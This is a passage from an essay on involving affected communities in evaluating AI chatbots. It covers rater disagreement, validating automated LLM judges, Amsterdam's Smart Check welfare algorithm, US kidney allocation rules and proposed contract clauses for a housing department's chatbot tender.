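Some disagreements come from mistakes or unclear wording and can be fixed without a voting rule. In the image study, a second researcher who had not attended the workshops applied the rubrics to 50 new images of each object. The two researchers agreed on every snake boat but on only 64% of the guide canes. One rule required a cane to have "sections that are a white color", which the second researcher took to mean at least two sections. Changing a few words would fix that. A rule against "heavy embellishment" on a saree is harder to fix, because the first researcher remembered which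 borders participants had liked and the second had only the written rule.

Raters also disagree because some are stricter than others. When the DisaBench raters scored the prompts for harmfulness, they ranked the categories in almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.99. Yet one rater's median score was 2 out of 5 and another's was 4. If raters differ this much in strictness when they judge answers, an answer's score depends partly on which two people read it.

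There are also real differences in what hurts people. In DisaBench, raters tended to give the highest harm scores to categories that matched their own disability. They agreed well on physical danger and stereotyping but hardly at all on pity. Most answers were safe, so raters who usually say "safe" will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 meaning no more agreement than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. The raters agreed on 73% of answers, but their average kappa was only 0.31, and for pity it was 0.09.

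*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of a hate-speech dataset with three raters per post, points out that a two-to-one split may reflect a real difference in values or one person misreading the post. Two or three ratings can't show which explanation is right, so the housing department should ask raters for a short reason whenever they call an answer harmful, and let raters who disagree read each other's reasons. A rater who says "I missed the second sentence" needs a different response from one who says "my last letter from the department began like this."

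### Majority, adjudication, separate scores or the spread

Once the mistakes are dealt with, the department still has to handle the remaining disagreements. Suppose ten claimants rate chatbot B's reminder about false information. Three of the four who have a mental health condition call the answer harmful, but only one of the other six does.

The answer passes by majority vote because six of the ten raters found it harmless. Voting is cheap and cancels out careless errors. If three raters each independently make a mistake 10% of the time, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. But voting also treats a minority's view as an error. If an answer would hurt a quarter of claimants and the rest would notice nothing wrong, a majority of three raters drawn at random from the claimants will call it harmful only 16% of the time.

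*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) uses real ratings to model what different demographic groups consider unsafe, and finds that most groups objected to some kinds of content that the majority had labelled safe. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a literature review, concludes that majority voting on subjective questions typically favours a Western, white, male perspective.

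In adjudication, someone with time to think decides the cases that split the raters. An adjudicator can read the raters' reasons, consult the rules and treat similar cases alike. This works well if the raters have missed a fact, but less well if they disagree about values, because expertise doesn't remove such disagreements. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports that qualified psychiatrists could not reliably agree on whether AI answers about mental health were appropriate. The researchers attribute this to different clinical philosophies, so choosing one psychiatrist to adjudicate would amount to choosing a philosophy.

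An adjudicator's decision should at least leave the original ratings intact. In *AURA-Eval* (2026), a test of whether AI agents notice and respond to risk, three people rated each of 243 items. They were unanimous on 165, split two to one on 67, and gave three different answers on 11. Reviewers assigned final labels to the unresolved cases but stored those labels separately from the original ratings, so anyone with the data can see where the raters disagreed.

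Scoring each group separately would show that B's reminder troubled three-quarters of the claimants with a mental health condition and a sixth of the others. The best evidence for scoring this way comes from a study of image ratings, *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 637 people from 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity to rate 1,000 AI-generated images, with 20 to 30 raters for nearly every image. Overall agreement was only 0.24 on a scale similar to kappa, but the researchers had deliberately chosen images that earlier raters disagreed about.

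Black raters tended to find the images more harmful to themselves than white raters did, and women more than men. A randomly chosen Black rater had a 0.57 probability of giving a higher score than a randomly chosen white rater, where 0.5 would mean no difference. For women compared with men, the probability was 0.55. These differences are real but small, and people within each group also disagreed a great deal, so one rater from each group would reveal very little about the groups. Narrower groups sometimes agreed more among themselves. Black raters aged 18 to 27, for instance, agreed with one another about 1.4 times as much as they did with everyone else.

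Separate scores thus need several raters per group, and the department may not find enough blind claimants who speak a minority language. Separate scores also don't settle what to do if groups want opposite things. A claimant who once had to repay money because nobody explained the rules may want the blunt warning that frightens someone else. The panel might then agree that the chatbot should give the warning only when a claimant asks about reporting a change.

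The department could instead report the spread, which for this answer is four out of ten. This is the most honest summary, and it lets other people apply their own rule. Averaging over many answers would hide the spread, since a harm rate of 20% could mean that every answer upset two people in ten or that a fifth of the answers upset everyone. But the city also needs a rule for deciding whether to sign the contract. The panel can provide one by writing the pass mark in terms of the spread, for example by allowing no more than five answers in 100 to draw objections from at least a third of raters.

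A much stricter rule, which may seem right for a harm as serious as losing a home, would fail an answer if any rater objects. This rule gets stricter as the department adds raters. If each rater independently makes the mistake of objecting to 5% of harmless answers, at least one of ten raters will object to about 40% of them. Suppliers would learn to make chatbots that say as little as possible.

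For the housing test, I would combine the methods according to the kind of harm. 

The benefits officer decides questions of fact. For everything else, at least three raters from the group the case concerns score the answer alongside three other claimants. The answer fails if most of either group calls it harmful. An objection from a single rater goes to two adjudicators, a claimant and an adviser from outside the department, who read the rater's reason and record their own reasons. The tester keeps every rating and publishes the harm rate under the agreed rule, the strictest rule and the most lenient rule. Yu and colleagues recommend that benchmarks also state whose values their judgements of harm reflect, which here would mean naming the groups that rated each kind of case.

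### An automated judge and the snake boats

People can't rate every chatbot conversation, so evaluators increasingly use automated judges. Johnson and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o could apply the community rubrics to 300 new images from five image generators. They compared its verdicts with those of the researcher who had run the workshops for each object. The last column of the table shows how often a judge that marked every image as failing would have agreed with the human scorer, a comparison the study did not make.

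| Object | Passed by the human scorer | Passed by the judge | Agreement | Agreement if a judge failed everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40% | 44% | 84% | 60% |
| Braille notetaker | 8% | 20% | 82% | 92% |
| Board game | 18% | 12% | 78% | 82% |
| Drum | 10% | 21% | 84% | 90% |
| Saree | 12% | 21% | 88% | 88% |
| Snake boat | 0% | 17% | 83% | 100% |

Agreement ranged from 78% to 88%, but the last column shows that for every object except the guide cane, a judge that never looked at the images would have done at least as well. In the clearest case, the snake boats, the human scorer found that none of the 50 images met the community's standard, while GPT-4o passed 17% of them. A company that relied on the judge would have published pictures of boats that people from Kerala had good reason to reject.

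The judge was much better at some criteria than others. It agreed with the human scorer 98% of the time on whether a cane had white sections, but only 39% of the time on whether the braille was arranged in valid cells. It often did poorly on shapes, layouts and materials, many of which participants had considered especially important. An overall agreement figure doesn't show these differences, so evaluators should check a judge on each criterion separately.

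A weakness of this comparison is that it used a single researcher's scoring as the human standard. On guide canes, the judge agreed with that researcher more often than the second researcher did, so some of the judge's apparent errors may come from vague criteria. But vague criteria don't explain much of the judge's error on the snake boats, because both researchers agreed completely on those.

### Giving a detector the community's rules

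One possible solution is to give the judge a community's own guidelines. Xu, Thieme and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Harm is not Universal* with toxicity detectors, models that screen content for harm. Researchers with long-standing ties to disabled communities wrote guidelines for images of blind people and of people with dwarfism, and two disability organisations helped refine them. Each set lists six harms, such as showing blind people in blindfolds or adults with dwarfism as fantasy characters.

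The team generated 2,400 images from community members' prompts about everyday life. Existing detectors had classed all of them as safe. Under the new guidelines, 32% of the images of blind people and 38% of those of people with dwarfism were harmful. Five of the expert researchers labelled the images to spare community members from offensive pictures, so the figures show how experts applied the guidelines. Most images had only one rater.

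Xu and colleagues then gave the guidelines to 15 models and measured their F1 scores. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of harmful images that a model flags with the share of its flagged images that are harmful. Even with the guidelines, most models, including GPT-5, scored close to zero, and the specialised safety detectors all did worse than random guessing.

Two simple changes helped: showing the model a few labelled examples, and breaking the guidelines into yes-or-no questions and failing an image if any answer was wrong. With the questions, GPT-4o scored 0.78 on images of people with dwarfism. On images of blind people, no method scored above about 0.50 in the main tests, compared with around 0.9 for detectors of ordinary toxic content. The experts had also agreed less about the images of blind people, so the guidelines may be part of the problem. Newer models may do better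 on both sets.

The researchers also trained small models on the guidelines and then deleted one harm from the list. The models still flagged some images for the deleted harm, and their scores on the remaining harms shifted by 16% to 23% on average. If the housing panel changes a criterion after a year, the department can't assume that a judge trained on the old list will follow the new one. Yes-or-no questions are easier to update, and claimants can read them.

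### Students who disputed the labels

All these checks treat some set of human labels as correct. In *When Youth Enter The Chat* (Santos-Deonizio, Malamut and colleagues, 2026), the people whose words a model had labelled got to question the labels themselves. The researchers had used GPT-5.1 to sort sentences from recorded maths lessons into categories such as "question", "claim" and "off-task". The model had one of its best results on "off-task", with an F1 score of 0.82 against labels by teachers and other adult experts.

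Four 13- or 14-year-olds

 from a class in the United States then went through the labels on their own conversations. They accepted most of them. But one girl, whom the researchers call Ximena, objected when the model marked "Math pisses me off" as off-task. She had said it while working on a problem with a friend, and argued that she was still talking about maths. A boy called Diego had said that he felt the answer was 28 "for some reason", and the model labelled this as a claim. He explained that he was only guessing and asked, "There's no guess?" The adults' list had no such category.

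Better prompting could not have fixed either problem, because the model was applying the adults' definitions much as they intended. A high score against expert labels shows only that a model can reproduce the experts' view, including its omissions.

The study is small, and the students had no say in the original categories. They may also have had a motive to dispute labels like "off-task" that make them look bad. A person's account of what they meant is strong evidence of their intention, but it doesn't determine what a label should measure. If a teacher wants to know how often pupils mention the numbers in a problem, Ximena's remark doesn't count, even if it was sincere. In that case, the researchers should give the label a narrower name than "off-task".

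The housing department could use the method cheaply by showing claimants the judge's labels on conversations they have agreed to share, and asking what the judge got wrong and which label is missing. For example, the judge may have recorded that a conversation "ended successfully" when the claimant had given up.

### When an automated judge may stand in for claimants

The department doesn't need a judge for the purchase. If six claimants rate each of the 300 answers and spend two minutes on each, the work takes 60 hours and costs £1,500 at the panel's rate of £25 an hour. The case for a judge is stronger once the chatbot is in use, because rating 50,000 conversations a year in the same way would take 10,000 hours and cost £250,000.

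A judge may take over a criterion if it does about as well as another claimant would. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test for undesirable behaviour in AI systems, used a simple version of this check. Six people rated 90 answers, with two people rating each answer, and the judge rated all 90. The judge's kappa with the human raters was 0.71, within 0.05 of the raters' kappa with each other. The comparison is needed because 0.71 alone doesn't show whether the judge did well on that task.

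*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) turns the same idea into a statistical test. The test draws three human ratings for each item and measures how well they agree across all the items. It then replaces one of the three with the judge's rating and measures agreement again. It repeats this on hundreds of random samples of the items to account for chance. The judge passes if the test can rule out, with the usual 5% risk of error, that including the judge increases disagreement by more than a tenth. If people agree at 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40 and a tenth of that is 0.04, so agreement with the judge included must stay above 0.56.

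The test needs at least three human ratings per item and works with about 100 items. Omar and colleagues advise against using it when human agreement is below 0.2, because a judge that answers at random can pass when agreement is that low. They tried 18 models on 20 datasets, and the judges passed in 35% of the combinations with a standard prompt and 47% with the best prompt for each. A department therefore can't assume a judge will pass, even if the same model has passed on another task.

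The main danger for affected communities is that a judge can pass while ignoring a minority. In simulations, a judge that followed the larger of two groups usually passed. An earlier method, *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), has a similar weakness. It accepts a judge that does well enough against at least half of the human raters, and the other half could include every blind claimant. Omar and colleagues recommend testing each group separately if its perspective matters, with at least three ratings per item from that group. The housing panel guarantees only two blind members, so the department would have to recruit more blind raters or leave those cases to people.

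How the department asks for ratings also matters. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) examines items that could reasonably receive more than one rating. The researchers found that common methods of checking LLM judges could select one that performed 34% worse than the judge chosen by a method that accounted for multiple reasonable ratings. Claimants should therefore be able to mark an answer as "could be either" instead of having to choose one rating.

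Checking a judge against an expert on only a few answers proves little. In Yu and colleagues' trial benchmark on teenagers' mental health, the judge matched an expert on 77% of 30 answers, but with so small a sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 59% to 88%. Most of the mismatches arose when the expert read a meaning beyond the literal words, as claimants do when they feel accused.

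Before the department lets a judge score live conversations, it could take these steps.

1. Three claimants from each group that the panel names rate the same 100 answers without seeing the judge's scores. The tester runs the test separately for each group and each criterion.
2. The tester adds 50 answers that claimants have already agreed are harmful, for each serious harm. If the judge catches all 50, it probably misses fewer than 6% of similar answers. A random sample might contain only two or three harmful answers, too few to reveal a judge that passes nearly everything, as Samiksha's judges did.
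3. The tester compares the judge with one that gives every answer the same score. A judge that can't beat this has learned nothing useful about the criterion.
4. Each month, claimants rate a random sample of the answers the judge has passed as well as those it has failed. If people read only the failures, nobody will notice what the judge misses.
5. The tester repeats the first three steps whenever the panel changes a criterion or the judge's supplier changes the model.

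An automated judge may well be reliable enough to score "answer too long to follow" but not "treats the claimant as a suspect". The department can then automate scoring for length and keep paying claimants to score how they are treated. If a product's score is close to the pass mark, people should rate the disputed answers even where the judge has been reliable, because a few errors could decide whether the city keeps the chatbot.

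## Getting the results into the decision

The department now has a harm rate for each chatbot, but a bad score doesn't stop a purchase unless somebody acts on it. Amsterdam piloted a riskier system, Smart Check, despite an advisory council's objections.

### Smart Check and the advice to stop it

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass the application to investigators, who may ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check to take over from caseworkers in deciding whom to investigate.

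MIT Technology Review, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw investigated the project together. Their report, Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), says the city hoped Smart Check would flag fewer people and find more errors among them. The city also hoped to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection, since anyone who receives too much has to pay it back. The model calculated a risk score from 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets and earlier benefits. It learned from 3,400 past investigations, so it could also learn the investigators' prejudices.

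Amsterdam had a Participation Council of up to 15 members to advise it on welfare. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2015), the ordinance that set up the council, reserved at least a third of the seats for people on benefits and the rest for candidates from organisations that represented them. The ordinance required the city's executive to expressly weigh the council's advice, but not to follow it or give reasons for rejecting it.

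City staff presented the model to the council in late 2021. In March 2022, after two more meetings, the council advised the city to stop. It objected to treating age as a sign of fraud and to the lack of democratic control over such algorithms. It also argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so processing everyone's personal data to find them was disproportionate.

According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research website, the developers responded by removing variables that might lead to discrimination and taking more care to show that they used personal data responsibly. The city then continued the project for another 20 months.

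Leaving out sensitive variables did not prevent bias. The model had no direct information about nationality, but other facts about a person can be correlated with it. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes a test on past applications in which the model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than citizens. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The developers then reweighted the training cases. Applications with real problems counted for less if the applicant had a non-Western nationality and for more if they had a Western one. The developers did the reverse for applications without problems. After this, the gap nearly disappeared in tests.

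In 2023 the city piloted the model on nearly 1,600 new applications, this time with consequences for the applicants. In early November, Hans de Zwart, a researcher at the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences who was advising the city, recommended ending the project. He argued that it would inevitably risk automating unequal treatment and that the city had not shown it was useful enough to justify the risk. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot. A committee of the city council received the final evaluation in February 2024 (Openresearch.amsterdam says February 2023, but that must be a mistake, because the pilot had not started by then). The elected city council agreed with Groot Wassink on 17 April 2024.

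### Two accounts of the pilot

The city and the journalists disagree about what happened in the pilot.

| Question | The city's account | The journalists' account |
|---|---|---|
| Did the model choose better than caseworkers? | It appeared to | It did about as well |
| Did it spare people from investigation? | It produced fewer false alarms | It flagged more people, although the aim was to flag fewer |
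| Was it biased? | The analysis was inconclusive | It was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than others |

The journalists' account has more evidence behind it, because Lighthouse Reports published its code and figures while the city's article gives no numbers. The officials' reason for stopping the pilot is also closer to the journalists' findings. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, told the journalists that the city could not definitely say the model did not discriminate.

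Neither account has strong evidence on whether the model beat the caseworkers. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications. The journalists also depended on the city for their data. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and sent back totals, and it could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. Lighthouse Reports thinks the model flagged too many people because the city set the threshold too low, which would have been easy to fix, but the new bias was harder to explain.

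Whether the model was biased also depends on how bias is defined. The city measured the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged. In the first test this was 17.7% for people without Dutch nationality and 13.7% for Dutch people, so the model was worse for non-Dutch applicants. But among the applicants it flagged, 33.3% of the non-Dutch and 39.6% of the Dutch had done nothing wrong, so by this measure it was worse for Dutch applicants.

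The city chose the first measure because an unnecessary investigation harms the person investigated. That seems reasonable, but it is a value judgement. In the housing test, claimants should choose whether the department compares languages by the share of all claimants who get a wrong deadline or by the share of deadline answers that are wrong.

### What the Participation Council changed

Both accounts confirm that the Participation Council got the city to remove variables, but it is much less clear that it helped end the project. The city went ahead despite the Participation Council's advice and stopped only after the pilot had gone badly and De Zwart had advised against continuing. Openresearch.amsterdam points out that the city council's concerns matched those of the Participation Council, but the city council could have reached them independently, and by then it had the results of the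 pilot.

The city treated an objection to the whole project as a list of faults to repair. Removing age from the model addressed the complaint about age, but not the complaint that screening everyone to catch 3% was disproportionate. Even a perfect result on a bias test would not have addressed that second complaint. Yet Goelzer (2024), in *Slimme Check*, credits the council with "valuable input" on the algorithm's design and use. Readers could easily conclude that the council had helped improve a system it supported.

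The city abolished the Participation Council in January 2024. *Intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024) attributes the decision to an evaluation that found the council was not working properly. There is no evidence that Smart Check played a part. But the decision took effect in early February, so the Participation Council, which had opposed the project, no longer existed when the city council voted on it.

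A year later the city created a new advisory council, also without a veto. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025) bars former members of the old council from joining, to give other people a turn. Bringing in new people is a good idea, but the rule excludes everyone who sat on the old council during the dispute over Smart Check. The housing department should avoid this by replacing only some of its panel each year and promising in the mandate to keep the panel until a year after the purchase.

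If the Participation Council had been able to veto the project in March 2022, the city would not have tried the model on real applicants. The city would also have saved some of the project's cost, which it later estimated at roughly €535,000. City council member Elisabeth IJmker and a colleague thought that money could have paid for more staff to contact people in person.

But a veto would not have made the existing process fair. While developing the model, the city also checked its caseworkers for bias and found they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. When the city dropped Smart Check, it went back to those caseworkers. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, told the journalists that the council had always said the existing process was discriminatory.

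A veto over live use alone would have been better than a veto over all research. The city could still have discovered the caseworkers' bias by testing the model on old applications, where a wrong flag had no consequences for the applicant. The council would then have faced a hard choice about live use, because the reweighted model looked fair in those tests. It could still have refused, since its objection about proportion did not depend on the model being biased.

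### Kidneys and the value of a forecast

Lay people can take part in a debate about an algorithm without understanding its code, as they did when the United States changed its rules for allocating kidneys. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) decides which patients are offered kidneys from dead donors. For years the main factor was how long someone had been on the waiting list. In 2003 the OPTN's board ordered a review, and new rules took effect on 4 December 2014, according to Data & Society's announcement of a talk by the researcher David Robinson. His book *Voices in the Code* tells the story of the change.

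One early idea was to rank patients by how many years of life they would gain from a particular kidney. This would have saved many years of life but moved kidneys from older patients to younger ones. Stanford HAI's *Evolution of an Algorithm* (2020), an article about Robinson's research, mentions an objection from a patient with an inherited kidney disease. The patient had kept their kidneys working longer by living healthily, and would have had lower priority because they were older when they needed a transplant. Others thought the system was too complicated, because a patient's place in the queue could change with each kidney offered.

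At a public forum in 2009, participants, including representatives of patient groups, recommended considering a simpler rule that would offer kidneys first to people within 15 years of the donor's age. In 2011 the committee in charge received feedback that the rule broke the law against age discrimination. John Friedewald, who chaired the committee, told KFF Health News that the Department of Justice had objected, "so we dropped it."

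The committee ran more than 50 simulations and published forecasts for the main options. The table combines figures from Friedewald's *Proposal to Substantially Revise the National Kidney Allocation System* (2013) with the share under the old rules, which comes from American Medical News (2011).

| Rule | Extra years of life | Transplants going to people aged 50 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Old rules, mainly waiting time | None | 57% |
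| Rank by years gained, sharing kidneys nationally | 34,026 | 10% |
| Rank by years gained | 25,794 | 29% |
| Match by age and expected survival | 15,223 | 46% |
| Match by age | 14,044 | 45% |
| Match by expected survival (adopted) | 8,380 | 52% |

Patients do not need to understand the simulation to see what each rule would do, so even though they may still disagree, they can argue about the same consequences. Someone aged 60 can ask whether it is fair to cut older people's share from 57% to 10%, and someone aged 25 can reply that the adopted rule gives up three-quarters of the largest possible gain.

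Patients' influence on the choice is hard to judge. OPTN's *Proposal to Substantially Revise The National Kidney Allocation System* (2012) attributes the end of ranking by years gained to complaints about complexity, many from transplant programmes. Lawyers ended age matching, an option the public forum had put on the agenda. Robinson thinks that public input helped build agreement on a fair process, but that legal and political authorities limited what it could achieve.

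The adopted rule gives the best 20% of kidneys first to the 20% of adults predicted to live longest after a transplant. The prediction comes from a formula with four factors, one of which is age. In Friedewald's figures, 97% of waiting patients aged 18 to 25 were in the favoured group, and nobody over 55 was. Eidelson (2013) notes that critics called this age discrimination too. The committee received 16 comments on the formula, some about age, and left it unchanged.

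Data helped settle some other disputes. The committee wanted to count the time patients had spent on dialysis before joining the waiting list. Eight comments opposed this, and a member of another network committee suggested a limit. The committee looked at how long patients of different ethnic groups had been on dialysis before joining, found that a limit would disproportionately harm minority patients, and kept its proposal. Other commenters feared that a new quality score would lead surgeons to discard more kidneys, but surgeons had already been seeing the score for over a year and were not discarding more than before.

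Forecasts also lead people to focus on whatever is measured. Robinson found that people argued a lot about fairness between age groups and other equity questions, but few noticed the boundaries of the areas where organs were first offered. Waiting times could be 20 times as long in one area as in another. In 2017 Miriam Holman, a New Yorker who urgently needed a lung, sued because a lung from just across the state border would have gone to a less sick person in New Jersey. The network later replaced fixed boundaries with a radius around each donor's hospital. Robinson therefore recommends public audits with annual reports, so that people can argue about what a system has done as well as what its designers expected.

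The housing department could publish a similar forecast before anyone decides on a chatbot. In its first test, 9 of A's 200 answers and 2 of B's gave too late a deadline. If real questions resemble those in the test, 20,000 questions a year would produce about 900 such answers from A and 200 from B. C made no such mistake in 200 cases, but it could still make up to about 300 a year. C would send as many as 3,000 questions to human advisers. Claimants can then discuss whether the lower risk is worth a longer queue, and the department can include its current telephone service in the comparison.

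### Public input at AI companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have both asked the public how their models should behave, but neither gave participants power over a release. In 2023 Anthropic trained an experimental model on the public's principles from Collective Constitutional AI, the project that Suresh and colleagues criticised. About half of the public's ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own list. The experimental model showed less social bias than one trained on the company's list and did about as well on tests of language and maths. Anthropic did not adopt the public's list for its products, but in March 2024 it said that it had added a principle from this project, about respecting disability rights, to the list for its Claude models.

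OpenAI reported a similar exercise in August 2025. Over 1,000 people from around the world judged how a model should answer difficult questions, and the company compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. Participants mostly agreed with the document. Where they disagreed, OpenAI made some changes but refused to allow political content tailored to particular people because of the risk of mass political targeting. That decision may be right, and OpenAI did explain it, but the company also chose the questions, interpreted the answers and decided which changes to make.

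These projects asked the general public about principles, whereas a community evaluation tests a product for particular harms. There seems to be no public case from 2026 in which affected people's findings delayed or changed the release of a major AI model. Companies may have made such changes privately, but then other communities can't learn from or check them.

### Who may publish the findings

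Some expert evaluators now have much stronger rights than community panels. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to its own employees'. The company cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These groups can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

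Even when evaluators have the right to publish, readers may not see the most important evidence. In November, METR reported on how fast Anthropic's AI research was accelerating. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers speed up.

Giving a community panel the right to publish should be easier in some ways. The housing panel judges answers that any claimant could get from the chatbot, so its findings contain few trade secrets. Most of the private information belongs to claimants such as Denise, who can decide what to share. The suppliers might ask for confidentiality in their contracts, so the city should include the panel's right to publish in the tender.

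It is harder to give the panel as much influence as METR has. A company benefits from the approval of a respected evaluator, and METR has staff who can write a technical report and answer the company's objections. A panel of 24 claimants would need money for an independent writer and a lawyer, or it could have the right to publish but no practical way to use it.

Amsterdam shows what can happen when only the commissioner writes the public record. *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry for Smart Check in the Algorithm Register, lists the system as "out of use" but still contains claims from before the pilot that the model was better than staff at choosing applications and treated groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics. It does not mention the Participation Council's advice or the pilot's result. The city last changed the entry in September 2025, almost two years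 after Groot Wassink stopped the project. A panel with the right to add a statement to such an entry could have corrected it.

### Four more clauses for the mandate

The housing mandate already lets the panel veto a chatbot that misses a pass mark and requires the head of housing to reply. The city could add four more clauses to tie the purchase more closely to the test.

10. Each harm chosen by claimants will have its own pass mark, and a good result on other criteria cannot make up for missing it. A chatbot that misses one of these marks will fail unless two-thirds of the panel vote to make an exception.
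11. The head of housing will personally sign the decision to buy or reject each chatbot. The signed decision will include the panel's results and an answer to each missed mark, and the city will name a replacement if the head leaves.
12. The panel may publish its findings ten working days after it sends them to the department and the suppliers. They may correct facts and ask for the removal of trade secrets or personal data. An independent lawyer will decide any dispute, and the published version will show where something is missing.
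13. A supplier may correct a chatbot and try again once. The tester will repeat the whole test with new wording before the city signs a contract.

If a chatbot misses one of these marks, clause 10 requires the panel's approval instead of giving the panel a veto, so officials have to persuade claimants to accept the failure. There may be good reasons to accept it, for example if the chatbot missed a mark by one answer and the telephone service is much worse.

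A personal signature makes it harder for a decision to get lost between departments. Before Amsterdam's pilot began, nobody had to explain publicly why the city was rejecting the advice to stop. City council members learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to start, and IJmker felt that officials were informing them rather than asking for their approval. The head of housing might still sign without reading the results, so the panel could present its findings in person and ask questions before the head signs.

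The ten days in clause 12 give a supplier time to point out that the panel has misread an answer. A longer delay would be risky, since the city could sign the contract before the findings appeared. The panel should also be able to publish a minority statement. Readers need to know if the two blind members think the chatbot is unusable, even when the other 22 are satisfied.

Clause 13 requires repeating the whole test because fixing one problem can cause another. When Amsterdam's developers reduced the gap between nationalities, the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. The supplier of chatbot A might fix its late deadlines by adding a long legal warning to every answer, which would frighten people and make the answers harder to follow. A would still pass if the tester repeated only the deadline questions.

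The clause allows only one retry because a weak product can eventually pass by luck. If a chatbot has a 30% chance of passing each time and the results are independent, it has a 66% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. A supplier that needs more attempts can enter the city's next tender.

Even a successful retest may not predict what will happen with real claimants. After its developers adjusted it, Smart Check looked fair on old applications, but a different bias appeared in the pilot. For the first month, the city could therefore have an adviser check every answer before a claimant sees it. This would be slow and expensive, and advisers might begin to approve answers without reading them properly. To check for this, the tester could slip in some answers that the panel knows to be harmful and count how many the advisers catch.

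## Finding out whether the input changed anything

Suppose the city buys chatbot B and announces that claimants "shaped the choice". That could mean claimants added a harm to the list, that their test cases changed the scores, or that the city would otherwise have bought chatbot A. It could also mean only that they came to the meetings. To check the claim, someone has to find out what changed and what would have happened without them.

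### Five things that can change

| What can change | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | The test now covers answers that treat claimants as suspects | The officials' list from before they met the panel, next to the final list |
| Test cases | Denise's question about her hospital stay is in the test | A record of who wrote each case |
| Scores or ranking | B overtakes A | Scores with and without the claimants' criteria, cases and ratings |
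| Decision | The city buys B instead of A | Good reason to think that the city would otherwise have bought A |
| Harm | Fewer claimants lose money because of a wrong deadline | Records of what happens to claimants, compared with similar people who used something else |

A change in one row may not lead to a change in another. Amsterdam removed variables from Smart Check after its Participation Council objected, but still went ahead with the pilot. A decision can also change before anyone has measured anything. Hughes and Duffy (2018), in *Public involvement in health and social sciences research*, describe how academics and health practitioners planned a study but abandoned their funding bid because stroke survivors and carers did not support the idea.

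Harm is the hardest of the five to check, and few people try. Wearn and colleagues reviewed 19 evaluations and found none designed to measure outcomes. Suppose 4% of claimants the city refuses now miss the deadline for a challenge, and the department wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 2%. It would have to follow about 1,100 refused claimants who use B and about 1,100 who use the telephone. That would show only whether B is safer than the telephone. To find out whether the claimants' input made people safer, the department would have to compare B with A, the product it would otherwise have bought. In the first month, while advisers check every answer from B, the tester could put the same questions to A, with personal details removed, and count the harmful answers from each.

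Participants' satisfaction is not evidence of any of these changes. A claimant may enjoy the meetings because the facilitator listened and the pay came on time, even if the department ignored every suggestion. Another may leave angry after losing a vote, although her test cases are the reason A failed. A satisfaction survey can show whether the department treated people decently, which is also worth knowing.

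The organisers' impressions are not much better. In *If the funders said to me*, an interview study about public involvement in research, researchers often struggled to say exactly what it had changed. They spoke more generally about how it had affected their thinking and given them confidence in the value of their research.

### How claimants' cases can disappear into an average

Suppose officials write 200 new test cases, and claimants add 20. The table shows how many each chatbot fails.

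| Test cases | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 from officials | 8 (4.0%) | 12 (6.0%) | 18 (9.0%) |
| 20 from claimants | 4 (20.0%) | 2 (10.0%) | 3 (15.0%) |
| All 220 together | 12 (5.5%) | 14 (6.4%) | 21 (9.5%) |

A does worst on the claimants' cases but still leads overall, because those cases make up only an eleventh of the test. A would have had to fail at least seven of the 20 to fall behind B. The claimants have changed the test cases but not the ranking, so the city buys the product it would have bought without them. The department could truthfully say its test included claimants' cases, and most readers would assume the cases had made a difference.

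With only 20 cases, A's two extra failures could easily be luck, even if those cases were scored separately. So the panel writes 100 cases, as the mandate allows, and the tester scores them separately and allows at most 10% failures. A fails 22, B fails 9 and C fails 14, so only B passes.

The separate pass mark matters as much as the larger number of cases. If the tester pools the 100 cases with the officials' 200, the claimants' cases change the ranking, and B leads with 7.0%, followed by A with 10.0% and C with 10.7%. But A just meets a 10% pass mark on the pooled test, so the city could still buy it, perhaps because it is cheaper. The mandate therefore gives each harm chosen by claimants its own pass mark.

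A and B differ by 13 percentage points on the claimants' cases. Both chatbots answered the same 100 cases, so the 95% interval for the difference depends on how many cases both failed. It could be as narrow as 6 to 20 points or as wide as 2 to 24. Treating the two sets of answers as independent samples would give an interval of roughly 3 to 23 points. Any of these intervals would be fairly good evidence that A is worse than B on questions like these.

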